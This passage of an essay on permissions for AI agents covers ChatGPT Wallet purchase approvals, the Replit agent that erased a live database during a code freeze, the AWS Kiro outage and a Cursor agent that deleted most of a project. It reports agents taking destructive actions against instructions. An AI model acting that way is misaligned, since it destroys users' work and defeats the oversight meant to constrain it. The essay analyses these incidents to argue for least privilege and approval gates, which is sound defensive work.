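The rules are stricter for purchases, at least those made through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on 13 November. Before a Dot pays, OpenAI requires the user to review the merchant, items, total and card, then authorize the purchase with a face or fingerprint check. The agent never receives the real card details (Engadget, *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*, 2026). Wallet does well on the working test for the power to approve, because a Dot that controls the user's computer still cannot supply a fingerprint. Wallet also shows the user the items,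 whereas an approval in Stripe's Link covers only an amount.

Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* points out that a Dot can also make approved purchases without Wallet, using cards the user has saved on shopping sites. Wallet's biometric check does not cover these purchases. The shop receives an order from a logged-in customer and has no reason to ask who placed it, so the user depends on OpenAI's software to get their approval first. Tom's Guide suggests telling the Dot never to buy anything without explicit consent and to treat a budget as a limit, not permission to spend. That is sensible advice, but deleting the saved cards would be more reliable.

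OpenAI also plans to let users set spending limits and approve some purchases in advance, according to *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* in The Indian Express. Those approvals would work like open mandates, and the Dot would make the final choice.

### Replit, Kiro and a deleted project

In the Replit case of July 2025, an agent erased a live database, which was later restored, during a code freeze that existed only as an instruction. Withholding the right to approve would not have prevented the deletion by itself, because the database ran the agent's command without requiring approval. The company needed to withhold the right to execute, for example by giving the agent a copy of the database to work on. Alternatively, it could have required a person to approve any change to the live database and withheld that right from the agent.

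An outage in December 2025 affected Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, and involved Kiro, the company's coding agent. Amazon attributes the outage to misconfigured human access, not to the agent.

That explanation is compatible with a failure of least privilege, because an agent working with a person's overly broad access has overly broad access too. Amazon can fairly reply that an engineer with the same access could have caused the same outage by hand. But an agent may choose a drastic step that an experienced engineer would reject, and carry it out before anyone notices. If Amazon's explanation is right, correcting the access was the essential repair. A rule that an agent must not approve changes to a live service would have helped only if the service itself refused unapproved changes, including those from an account with too much access.

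Zhong and colleagues collected a case in which a user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its protection against deleting files so that the agent could clear out duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Such agents normally have all of the user's file permissions, so once the protection was off, there was little to prevent a mistaken command from deleting the user's work.

Here a narrower approval might well have prevented the loss. The user wanted to let the agent delete some duplicates but could do so only by permitting deletion in general, and that permission remained in force after the job ended. An approval tied to a list of files would have covered only the duplicates. The user would still have had to read the list, but entries for almost every file in the project would have been hard to miss.

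None of the harms in the 290 reports, whether overwriting, deleting or leaking, requires a right to approve anything. A purchasing agent that cannot release the $48,000 payment could still erase the supplier records or send them to a stranger if its account allows it. The company has to withhold those execution rights too, or require a step that only a person can complete before the agent can use them.
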